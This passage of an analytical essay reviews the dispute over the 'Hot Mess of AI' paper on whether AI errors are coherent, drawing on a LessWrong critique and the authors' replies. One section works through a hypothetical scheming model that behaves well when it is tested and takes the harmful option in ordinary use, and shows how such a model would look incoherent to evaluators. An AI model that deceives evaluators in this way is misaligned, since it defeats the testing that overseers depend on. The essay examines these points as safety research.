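The most detailed criticism came from RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post published soon after the paper. He accused the researchers of equivocating by defining incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, then drawing conclusions that make sense only if the word has its usual meaning. By their definition, he argued, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost maximally incoherent, and he asked why that should reassure him that it wouldn't coherently act against his interests. He also noted that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent.

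RobertM also thought the abstract emphasised the results selectively. It reported that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". He accepted this but thought the evidence on size was mixed at best and leaned towards larger models being more coherent. On four of the five groups of questions, for instance, Gemma 3's errors became more consistent as model size increased. He thought the researchers could honestly have reported the finding on task length by itself.

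His own first version overstated the opposite trend, saying that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. He changed this after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed to experiments where the relationship was unclear.

Another commenter, who had read only the blog post, said it reminded them of McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics. The comparison fits, though the share of error due to variance is at least well defined and would be worth measuring whatever it is called.

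One of the paper's authors replied beneath the post and agreed with some of the criticism. The author wrote that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The reply listed two other things people might mean by coherence, which the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single response are related. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

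Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which he said the team had put together hastily, but he defended the paper. In his view, two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the survey and the synthetic optimiser, show a robust link between greater intelligence and less consistent errors. He considered the third, the experiment with language models answering questions, mixed. That experiment is the only one of the three that measured the errors of the systems people are worried about.

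He also defended the use of a ratio. He argued that AI companies work to reduce a model's total error and put no particular pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance, so the interesting question is what the remaining failures will look like. He thought RobertM's imaginary system would be much better than one with the proportions reversed, since bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across many copies of the model. This is reasonable when the two systems have the same total error. A thousand copies that each make a different mistake in a company's accounts are less dangerous than a thousand that all move money to the same place. But the argument doesn't help compare systems whose total errors differ, as X's and Y's do.

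Sohl-Dickstein trusts trends in measured error more than thought experiments for predictions about superintelligence, because such trends have often held as models grew. That has been true of total error, but among language models the trend in the share of error due to variance changes direction with the difficulty of the question, so it is hard to know what to extrapolate.

Johnston, who also found the name questionable, gave a better argument for the paper's relevance than the paper does. Some people who worry about misalignment expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Such a model would competently pursue the wrong goal by the best method it had, so its failures should usually look alike, whereas a merely confused model could fail differently each time. Varying failures are therefore some evidence of confusion, although Johnston considered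 the evidence from these experiments extremely weak.

His argument implies a real prediction, but the experiments are poorly suited to testing it. A model with a secret goal of gaining power would not advance that goal by getting a chemistry question wrong, so its mistakes on GPQA would be ordinary ones, as varied as those of an honest model. To distinguish the two, researchers would need tasks in which the suspected goal and the correct answer lead to different behaviour, just as HANS used sentences in which word overlap and meaning led to different answers.

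### A deceptive model that passes the test

RobertM complained that the paper ignored deceptive schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals until they can safely act on their own. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the framework covers them. He argued that a schemer's failures would appear as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want.

That is correct if the evaluator observes the failures. Suppose a scheming model answers safety questions correctly when tested, except in 2% of runs, when a careless slip always produces the same wrong answer. In ordinary use, it takes the harmful option every time.

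| What the evaluator observes | Accuracy | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Only tests | 98% | 0.98 |
| Only ordinary use | 0% | 0 |
| Equal numbers of both, without knowing which is which | 49% | 0.49 |

Judged on the tests alone, this model would fall close to the "hot mess" end of the scale, because its only visible errors are slips. An evaluator who also included ordinary use would still count nearly half of the error as random, even though a simple rule governs almost everything the model does.

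Models can often tell when they are being tested, so the possibility isn't far-fetched, though nothing in the paper suggests that the models it studied were scheming. Sohl-Dickstein himself made much the same point in 2023, when he wrote that AI systems which steadily pursue a subtly wrong goal "may seem cooperative" until that goal conflicts with human interests, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage. If so, errors found in testing will tend to be incoherent whether or not a model has a hidden goal.

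### What the researchers changed

In the revised blog post, the researchers consistently refer to the incoherence of errors. They replaced the lesson that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower point that larger models' errors won't necessarily be more coherent. They also replaced a warning about the dangers of unpredictable AI with a paragraph on the limits of their method, which needs clear targets such as labels and so can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. They had called their results evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence" for this.

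The paper's abstract changed less. In the original, which RobertM quoted, "incoherence" varied with model size in a way that depended on the experiment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, uses "error incoherence" in the definition and when describing this variation, which it now says depends on the task as well as the experiment. But the next sentences still describe larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings and conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate "incoherence".

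Both abstracts also contain the same prediction about safety. They suggest that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The new name makes it clearer what the researchers measured, but the prediction depends on the same premises about labels, goals and behaviour outside tests.

The new name makes matters worse where the paper uses the 2023 survey as evidence about size. The paper inverts the survey's coherence rankings and labels them "error-incoherence", but the people who made those rankings were judging whether a jellyfish or a corporation seems to have a single goal, and nobody had measured any errors.
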